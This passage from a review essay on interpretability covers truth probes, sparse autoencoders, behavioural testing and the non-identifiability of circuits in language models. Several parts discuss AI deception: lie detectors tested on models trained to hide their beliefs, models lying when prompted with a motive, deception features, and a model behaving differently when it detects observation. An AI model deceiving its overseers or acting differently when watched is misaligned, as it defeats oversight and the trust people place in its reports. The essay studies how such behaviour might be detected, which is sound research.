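a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones.

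A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements will point along t_G + t_P, because p is always +1 in its training data. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so that the probe points along (1, 2):

| Statement | Activation minus topic average | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
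| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe is right about the first two statements and wrong about the others, while t_G alone gets all four right. In general, the probe's scores for true and false negated statements differ by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). If t_P is the longer of the two, the probe gets negation backwards, and if they are equally long it can only guess. So a score well below 50%, like those Levinstein and Herrmann found, doesn't show that a probe has missed truth altogether. It may have found truth mixed with something else. (Their probes were not linear, so the formula applies to them only loosely.)

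Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA3-8B and found that t_G separated true from false statements, including negated ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. A similar pair of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and other models. They then built a classifier from t_G plus a small correction for polarity. It was about 94% accurate on topics it had not trained on, no better than an ordinary linear probe also trained on negated statements. But it did better than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of text. They had the model play roles such as an estate agent selling a termite-infested house, and sorted its replies by hand into lies and honest answers. On the 104 clear cases, their classifier was right 94% of the time and the ordinary probe 79%.

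The role-play result is impressive for a classifier trained only on simple facts, but it comes from a small sample from 26 scenarios, and the prompt in the published example includes the truth about the termites. Bürger and colleagues also did not test how changing the two directions affects the model's output. When they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe trained on statements about cities could still separate the true ones from the false, though it failed on other topics. So even in a model with a general truth direction, an accurate probe may be detecting something that correlates with truth only on some topics.

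Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a network trained only to predict text may learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the next statement better. They built a one-layer transformer in which representing truth is useful by design. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. If this is also the main reason real models represent truth, the direction should work best for the sort of fact that clusters in ordinary text, and might not cover a sum the model has never seen.

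### How far the direction reaches

Poulis and colleagues tested roughly that by training probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" to sums with three operations and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a truth probe generalises depends on the layer it is trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and generalised well only from the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction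 for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

This corrects *Truth is Universal* on an important point but also supports the paper's explanation, under which probes should reverse in exactly those layers where t_P is the stronger direction. The mechanisms view still has to explain which heads or MLPs remove the polarity-sensitive part, which fades between about layers 7 and 16, and on what sort of sentence they might fail to remove it.

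The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the old one. With some instruction of this kind, though, probes trained on one-step sums transferred perfectly to facts about cities. Harder tasks were a more serious obstacle. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that require counting among five, while a probe trained on that task scored 0.82. So some information about truth was available, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. For three-step sums under one of the prompts, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59, perhaps because the model had not worked out the answer and there was nothing for the probe to detect. Checking the models' own answers would help to distinguish a missing representation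 from one located elsewhere, but Poulis and colleagues did not do this.

Other tests also found limits to how well probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposed that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, its probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to difficult question-answering tests. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) studied three models' answers to questions and found that probes for one task generally failed on another. Probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely different parts of the activation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used a single task, answering medical questions. Changing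 the register left the truth direction largely intact, but switching to another collection of questions disrupted it much more, even when both collections came from medical exams.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) varied the network, whereas all these tests varied only the inputs. Cooney tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 ordinary models with up to a trillion parameters, which lied because a prompt gave them a motive to. All four detectors worked better on the more capable of these models. He also tested them on 13 models that researchers had trained to hide what they believe, and whose hidden beliefs he checked against their written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes part of that to selecting beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes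 that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

The truth direction carries over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that it reflects something general inside the model and is not an artefact. But it is not universal. Researchers discovered each of its limits by trying new inputs, and nothing about the direction itself had indicated beforehand where it would stop working.

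### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept its maker was looking for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the network's concepts without a list drawn up in advance. An autoencoder is a second network that takes in an activation x and tries to reproduce it as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, which is never negative. Templeton and colleagues train the autoencoder to minimise the average of

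‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ, without using fewer features. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active features.

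Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience, and another to transport infrastructure. Many respond to the same concept in several languages and also in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

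This is the strongest evidence of transfer for any of these methods. Claude itself accepts images, so what transferred was the autoencoder's set of directions, which were learned from text but also applied to images. If the autoencoder had learned only patterns of wording, a photograph of the bridge should not have activated its feature for the bridge. The feature is not entirely specific, however, since other bridges can also weakly activate it.

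To test whether the model uses the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. Asked about its physical form, the model then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that later components respond to the direction when it is far stronger than it ever is in ordinary text. Beckmann and Queloz go a little too far when they take experiments like this to show that the model actively exploits the feature to produce its output. An intervention can create an effect that normal operation lacks, as with Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways. Turning the feature off on a question about the bridge, and seeing the answer get worse, would be better evidence about what the model does normally.

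The list of features is also incomplete. The reconstruction may leave up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of ten million tokens. Chalmers mentions that just over half of London's boroughs seem to have a feature of their own. Presumably Claude has information about the others, so a model can have a concept even if no feature for it has been found. Anyone using the features as a warning of a rare and dangerous behaviour would have to worry that the list has no feature for it.

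The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how researchers set it up. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts need a larger autoencoder before they get their own feature. The objective doesn't guarantee that two runs from different random starting weights will find the same directions, and a low value of the objective is only a proxy for what researchers want. Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes. They found features for deception and power-seeking, but note that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature with a convincing label may therefore be a poor lie detector, and the only way to find out is to test it against known lies, as Cooney did with his probes.

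### Reading beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants interpretability to do more than list a model's active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents that a war has broken out, it may believe this or be trying to bring it about. His alternative, propositional interpretability, describes a system by its attitudes to whole propositions, such as belief or desire. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, he uses "attitude" in a broad sense in which even a thermostat has a goal.

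Existing methods provide parts of this. A truth probe is a first attempt to read belief, but a researcher has to specify each proposition in advance. Autoencoders don't need such a list, but they yield concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers sees promise in work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name the model had tied to which country. By combining the results, they could tell that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. None of these methods handles goals well. Training a truth probe requires statements whose truth is known, and there is no comparable source of labels for goals.

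*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) sets out four conditions, proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, for counting an internal state as a belief. Such states should mostly be true, fit together logically, work the same way across subjects and guide what the system does. The truth direction is mostly accurate for simple facts. From the middle layers on, it also handles negation correctly, which is a test of whether the states fit together logically. It carries over poorly to other subjects as soon as a task requires counting or several steps of arithmetic. Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat false statements as true, which is evidence that the direction guides what the model does, but Friedman and Duede report that other philosophers still find the evidence unclear.

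Friedman and Duede doubt that better probes would settle the matter, partly because they think probes miss the context in which a model acts. They also raise a problem about labels. "True" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same statements in any training set, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The choice of label can matter, as researchers found with the Othello network when they got very different results by labelling its squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both labellings describe the same board, but "mine" and "yours" switch colours whenever the turn passes to the other player. Separating truth from expert opinion in the same way would require statements that the experts get wrong and the model has the information to get right, and very few people can write those.

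## The cases for prediction without mechanism and for behaviour first

Someone who only wants to know when a network will fail may not need to understand how it works. A falling barometer is useful to a sailor even though it doesn't cause the storm. Li and colleagues think that a network's internals can be useful in the same way. In their bracket networks, some of the attention patterns associated with the nesting rule worked against it, yet the patterns were still good predictors of which rule a network would follow.

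### Internals as signs

Li and colleagues place their view in an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in scientific theories, such as quarks and gravity, refer to things that exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists, such as the physicist Pierre Duhem, hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, and that a concept only has to help with that. Some instrumentalists about the mind deny that people literally have beliefs and desires, but still use these concepts to predict what people will do. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure in a network similarly. They don't insist that a nesting mechanism exists, as long as they can use its apparent traces to predict how the network will treat a new string.

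This is a fairly mild instrumentalism. Li and colleagues still want to know which algorithm a network follows, and they describe attention patterns as traces that the algorithm leaves, which suggests that there is one. But they give up the claim that the patterns carry out the algorithm.

Li and colleagues also ask why interpretability should insist on causal tests when other sciences often manage without them. In genetics, correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use this link even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change how painkillers work. Interventions also have problems. Editing a single gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Experimenters then unintentionally select cells in which the p53 response is defective, which can distort cancer research. Li and colleagues see no reason why isolating one mechanism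 in a neural network should be easier.

The comparison is fair for interventions, but geneticists find their correlations by studying many people. Li and colleagues also had many networks to study, 270 bracket networks in all, and could check which rule each one followed. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading language model, each with a known pattern of failures, from which to learn the warning signs.

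Their practical aim is to give models something like the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the edge cases where it may fail. For instance, if researchers knew which internal structures go with a language and which with a task, they might tell whether a model can do that task in that language before anyone relies on it.

### High-level laws

Physicists have long made predictions without following the parts of a system. The pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an ideal gas obey

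PV = nRT

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. If a sealed, rigid container warms from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by 10%. Nobody needs to track a single molecule to work this out.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) proposes to describe language models in this way, because predicting the behaviour of a large interacting system from its neurons, heads and circuits is often intractable. It looks for macrostates, which are coarse descriptions of the activations, and for laws that govern how one macrostate leads to the next. Physicists call this an effective theory. Such a theory is deliberately limited and includes a statement of where it applies. That makes the idea attractive for predicting failures, because we can use the stated limits to identify where not to rely on its laws.

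*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that would predict large-scale quantities from first principles. It compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expects each to help the other.

Some candidate laws already exist. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes neural collapse, in which the activations and weights of a trained network's last layer settle into a symmetric arrangement that favours wide margins between classes. Researchers have since extended this law to earlier layers and to language models. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives counterparts of temperature, entropy and the three laws of thermodynamics, assuming that the training loss landscape is shaped like a river valley,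 steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

These laws describe how training proceeds or the structure it produces. We can't use them to predict what a trained model will do with a particular prompt, just as we can't use the temperature of a gas to predict where one molecule will go. A single odd prompt can be enough to make a model misbehave, and a law about averages could easily fail to predict that. A law about how activations change as a model runs, which is the goal of the effective-theory proposal, would be more useful here.

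The gas law also shows how knowledge of the parts can supplement a high-level law. The gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure because molecules take up space and attract one another. Experimenters could have found this limit by measurement alone, but knowing about the molecules lets them explain why it exists and predict which gases will reach it at lower pressures.

### Starting from behaviour

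Friedman and Duede would study a language model's behaviour before its internals. They want to know when people can trust a model, how to steer it and whether anyone can predict what it will do. Researchers often approach these questions by trying to find out what the model believes, wants and intends. They list what a belief normally does, look for an internal state that does those things, and call that state a belief. Friedman and Duede think the tools for reading internal states are too fragile to justify that label.

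Their best argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may act in court as though her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptances guide what people do, can occur in any subject area and must fit together to some degree. An internal state could therefore meet most of the proposed conditions for belief and still be only an acceptance.

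Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances depend on what is at stake. The lawyer, for example, might refuse to bet her own money on her client's innocence. To tell which state a model is in, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see whether the model still treated the statement as true. According to Friedman and Duede, ordinary probes are too coarse for this, and designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself.

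The argument shows that reading a state in one context isn't enough, but probes could still be useful, because a researcher could also run one while she varied the stakes. If the model's answers changed but the probe's reading did not, she would have some evidence that the model was accepting one thing and representing another as true. Behaviour alone could not give her that evidence. Friedman and Duede agree that probes are informative, and deny only that they provide the largest part of the answer.

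Intentions raise a similar problem. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find features for the last word of the second line before Claude writes that line. The philosopher Iwan Williams pointed out that a rhyme the model doesn't choose can still influence the line, and took this as evidence against a human-like commitment to the chosen word. Friedman and Duede reply that people with a firm plan often keep a backup, and carry out the first plan in a way that leaves the backup open. The same internal finding is therefore consistent with both having and lacking such a commitment.

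They model their alternative on a 2017 argument by John Krakauer and colleagues that neuroscientists were studying circuits without first studying what animals do. Weakly electric fish, for example, find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that such signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey affects only a small area. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

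This example ends with the discovery of a mechanism, so it supports studying behaviour before mechanisms, but not instead of them. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, recommend the same order for language models. They want researchers to identify which behaviours explain a model's performance across many tasks, partly so that those looking for mechanisms know what to explain.

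Friedman and Duede call their own proposal ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They treat a conversation as a language model's environment and suggest four ways to vary it:

- the model's training and standing instructions
- the wording and purpose of the prompts
- the tools the model can use
- how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on

The tests should also be severe, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense. A severe test of a hypothesis is one that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A counting network would get every string like `())(` wrong, so a few dozen of them would test the nesting rule much better than a million familiar strings, which are not a severe test.

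One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They also gave the models a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. Then the models debated the subject, faced attempts at persuasion or read about it. When Geng and colleagues repeated the questions, both the stated views and the choices had shifted significantly. Anyone deploying a model in long conversations can use this result without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

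In another example, Duede, working with Sui and others, found that hallucinated answers are measurably more story-like than accurate ones, so an unusually story-like answer may deserve a closer check. Story-likeness is a barometer of the kind that Li and colleagues want, except that it is measured from the output instead of the activations.

### What it takes to have an ability

Behavioural tests need an account of what a pass or a fail tells us. A model may pass because it has memorised the answers, or fail because of a badly worded prompt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, address both problems with a conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. Their more exact version is as follows:

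A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across tasks of type X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

The background conditions include the prompt, the way of splitting text into tokens and the procedure for choosing the next token from the model's scores. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean being "directed at doing X", which doesn't require the model to have a will. They suggest a behavioural test in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't.

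Their example is a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" The answer is correct, but whether it is evidence that the model can add depends on what else is in the prompt. The expected results of the test are:

| Instruction in the prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | yes |
| Always output 57 | 57 | 57 | no |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | any number in the range | any number in the range | no |

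To evaluate an ability, researchers would discard the outputs on which the model wasn't trying to do the task and count the successes among the rest. They would repeat this under several sets of background conditions, because success under any one set is enough to show that the model has the ability.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways of improving a model's score. In their view, putting solved examples in the prompt helps partly by getting the model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it is trying. They think training on human feedback usually makes a model less likely to try to produce hate speech but leaves the ability intact, which would explain why the right prompt can still get the model to produce it. A perfect content filter on the output would only mask the ability.

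A harder case is a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would say that training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible repair: a model can do X only if some action is practically available to it that would lead to X if attempted. For a model that outputs text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so under this condition it lacks the ability.

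### When the correlation shifts

The main risk for instrumentalists is that a sign is reliable only while something keeps it connected to what it predicts. A doctor who uses hair colour to make predictions will make mistakes in a town where many people dye their hair. If she knows that the link is genetic, she can anticipate these mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this problem. They predicted which networks follow the nesting rule by checking for attention heads that track where the nesting goes wrong. On randomly chosen networks, this method had an AUROC of 0.85. Depth, width and weight decay, which are known without looking inside the network, did better at 0.95. But on networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the AUROC fell to 0.54 using these settings, which is close to guessing, and only to 0.73 using the attention heads.

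So the internal sign lasted better than the external one, as an instrumentalist would hope. But at 0.73, it still ranks a nesting network below a non-nesting one about a quarter of the time. All these networks were also small and trained on the same task, and a bigger change might well make the sign less accurate.

Instrumentalists can answer that causal findings may also fail to carry over to new inputs. In the same networks, the effects of ablation on familiar strings were only weakly related to its effects on new ones, so a researcher who insisted on causal evidence could also have drawn the wrong conclusion. That seems right, so an ablation result on familiar inputs is not guaranteed to hold on new ones. Still, knowing why a sign works helps in judging when it will stop working. Li and colleagues can only conjecture why heads that suppress the nesting rule should accompany it. The heads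 may be by-products of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on new strings. Until someone finds out which, it is hard to say under what conditions the sign is reliable.

### What behaviour leaves open

Behavioural tests have a different weakness. Even a severe test can fail to distinguish between several rules, and testers can make it severe only against the alternatives they have thought of. For example, short strings like `())(` rule out plain counting, but not the mixed rule that switches to counting when a string has more than forty brackets.

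Harding and Sharadin's test for trying has the same limit. Suppose someone rearranges `(()())` into `())(()`, which breaks the nesting. A network that is trying to check nesting should change its answer, while a counting network would still accept the string, so the test would expose it. But Harding and Sharadin recommend trying only changes that the model could meet where people will use it. If it will meet only familiar strings, the test would leave out this rearrangement, and the counting network would count as able to check nesting in that setting. They accept this consequence, and give the example of a man who has memorised every vase he will meet at an auction house. He can detect forgeries there, though he has no general ability to do so. This is a sensible way to talk about abilities, but we can't infer from an ability in this narrow sense how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs.

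They also concede that behaviour can't settle which explanation of an output is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. Their account is therefore less purely behavioural than it first appears. It defines an ability by the conditional, but internal evidence can help researchers decide whether the model was trying.

Friedman and Duede concede instead that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They regard the slow progress this implies as a virtue, since it keeps researchers from claiming more than they have tested. Their caution is good advice for deciding whether to deploy a model, but people deploy models in contexts that nobody has tested, and there the advice amounts to waiting. They also mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. More tests that it can detect would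 not solve that problem, but internal evidence might.

Supporters of mechanistic research often start from the fact that different algorithms can produce the same outputs, as the Clock and the Pizza do for modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* accepts this but denies that behavioural and mechanistic research are rivals. Careful tests of edge cases and patterns of breakdown can reveal signs of a particular algorithm. For example, the errors of Zhong and colleagues' damaged Pizza network revealed its algorithm, but the researchers knew which errors to look for because they had already worked out the mechanism.

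## Whether there is a single structure to identify

Networks that give the same answers can work differently inside, as the Clock and the Pizza do. But researchers have usually assumed that any one network has a single mechanism for a given task, so they write about "the" indirect-object circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check exhaustively. In these networks, several incompatible explanations usually passed the same tests equally well, which means the explanations were non-identifiable.

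### Counting explanations

Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate results differ. Explaining the network means saying which gates it computes and which neurons compute them.

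Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect-object task. Others start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, each of which has two stages, and found more than one answer at every stage:

| Question | Test | Result for the XOR network |
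|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the task? | Run every possible subnetwork alone | 85 circuits make no mistakes |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Read each neuron as a logic gate | About 536 consistent readings per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Interchange interventions for two formulas | Both formulas fit perfectly |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | Try every group of neurons | 159 perfect placements for the two formulas together |

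One circuit can have so many readings because its neurons' activations can be divided into "on" and "off" in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The neuron computes "or" if we count every activation above 0.5 as "on", but it computes "and" if we count only those above 1.5. Méloux and colleagues accepted either reading as long as they could also read the next layer's neurons as gates acting on the result. The 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total.

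As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

Some of this variety is harmless. The two readings of the invented neuron are both true of it, and they differ only in where they divide its values. XOR also has just four inputs, so there are few cases that could show an explanation to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. Language models do many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations in the same way, but they also have far more components. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

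### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interchange interventions rule out almost nothing if researchers may describe the activations however they like. These interventions are meant to be a stricter test than comparing outputs.

Distributed alignment search converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates, replaces some of these with their values from another input, and converts the result back:

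h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates replaced)

The function φ is the alignment map. In the standard method it is linear, much like a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any reversible function.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem says that a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

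- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why the theorem holds. Because every input leaves a unique pattern, φ can work like a lookup table from the pattern to the input, and from the input to the algorithm's intermediate results. It puts each result in its own coordinate, where it can be swapped. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can supply a pattern that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map has then done all the algorithm's computation, and the network has only turned the final pattern into an output.

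Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be learned from a limited set of examples, which the theorem doesn't establish. They trained flexible maps on Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. For the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear and picks the answer accordingly. On prompts held back from the map's training, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. On a simpler task, though, accuracy for one of three algorithms never got far above 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was not flexible enough.

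Linear maps behaved much more like a good test. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. But a linear map can find only information that lies along directions, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps did almost perfectly at every layer. The intermediate results may have disappeared by the third layer, or they may have remained in a form that no linear map can isolate.

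Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and point out that researchers had the same argument about probes without settling it. Testing on a network with random weights can at least expose the worst cases. If a map finds the algorithm there too, its success in the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

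Researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, but they can search for a circuit repeatedly and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, which tests copying, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. For each model and condition, Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, the method that removes connections one at a time, on three fresh samples, producing 75 circuits in total.

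In the largest model, using new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. Two circuits from the same band shared on average 39% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. The second gain is 97% of the first, compared with 81% in the smallest model. Connections that ACDC had selected only for rare words therefore helped nearly as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did practically as well as the full circuits. When the researchers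 swapped activations between bands in the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time.

To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The researchers then applied the procedure to these models and found that connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

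Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same job. When a model has several routes and needs no single one of them, small differences in the data determine which one remains after pruning. But the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

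### Circuits that differ and fail differently

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Documentation based on a circuit is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written a contradictory account.

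Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make when searching for a circuit, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the score and the wording of the prompts, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they were in, two statements conflicted 27% of the time. Random circuits of matching size conflicted 38% of the time, so the searches do find something, but not reliably enough for an analyst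 to file the resulting statement.

Mahale also addresses the possibility that all these circuits do the same thing. Two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right or wrong in 60.3% of cases. Some agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p − p_chance)/(1 − p_chance)

where p is the observed agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Here it was 0.015, which means that chance alone would have given about 59.7%. Learning that one circuit fails on a prompt therefore says almost nothing about whether another circuit will.

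### How far the two studies conflict

Unlike Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the method the same, Mahale changed the method, including the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues argued that the type of ablation partly defines the task, so two of Mahale's circuits may differ because they explain different tasks.

The circuits also differ in quality. About a third of Mahale's have only ten connections, and circuits that small were right on about half the prompts, no better than guessing between the two names. There is no reason to expect two circuits that barely work to fail on the same prompts. Makou and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in their four larger models. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate.

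The choice of metric accounts for more of the conflict. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but they don't correct this for chance. If two circuits each have accuracy q and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Average accuracy in these four models ranged from 88% to 96%, and the formula gives 79% and 92% for those two values. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that Makou and colleagues' circuits may agree on individual examples hardly more than Mahale's do. Makou and colleagues' case for a shared mechanism depends on their tests of shared connections and swapped activations, neither of which Mahale ran.

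Both studies define circuits by their connections, so the level of detail doesn't explain the conflict. It may explain why earlier researchers overlooked such differences, since many of them kept every outgoing connection of a selected component. When Makou and colleagues did the same with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. The role of the task is unknown, because nobody has run both sets of tests on the same model and task. GPT-2 small has backup heads for the indirect-object task, which may mean there are more alternative circuits for a search to find. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a Pythia model.

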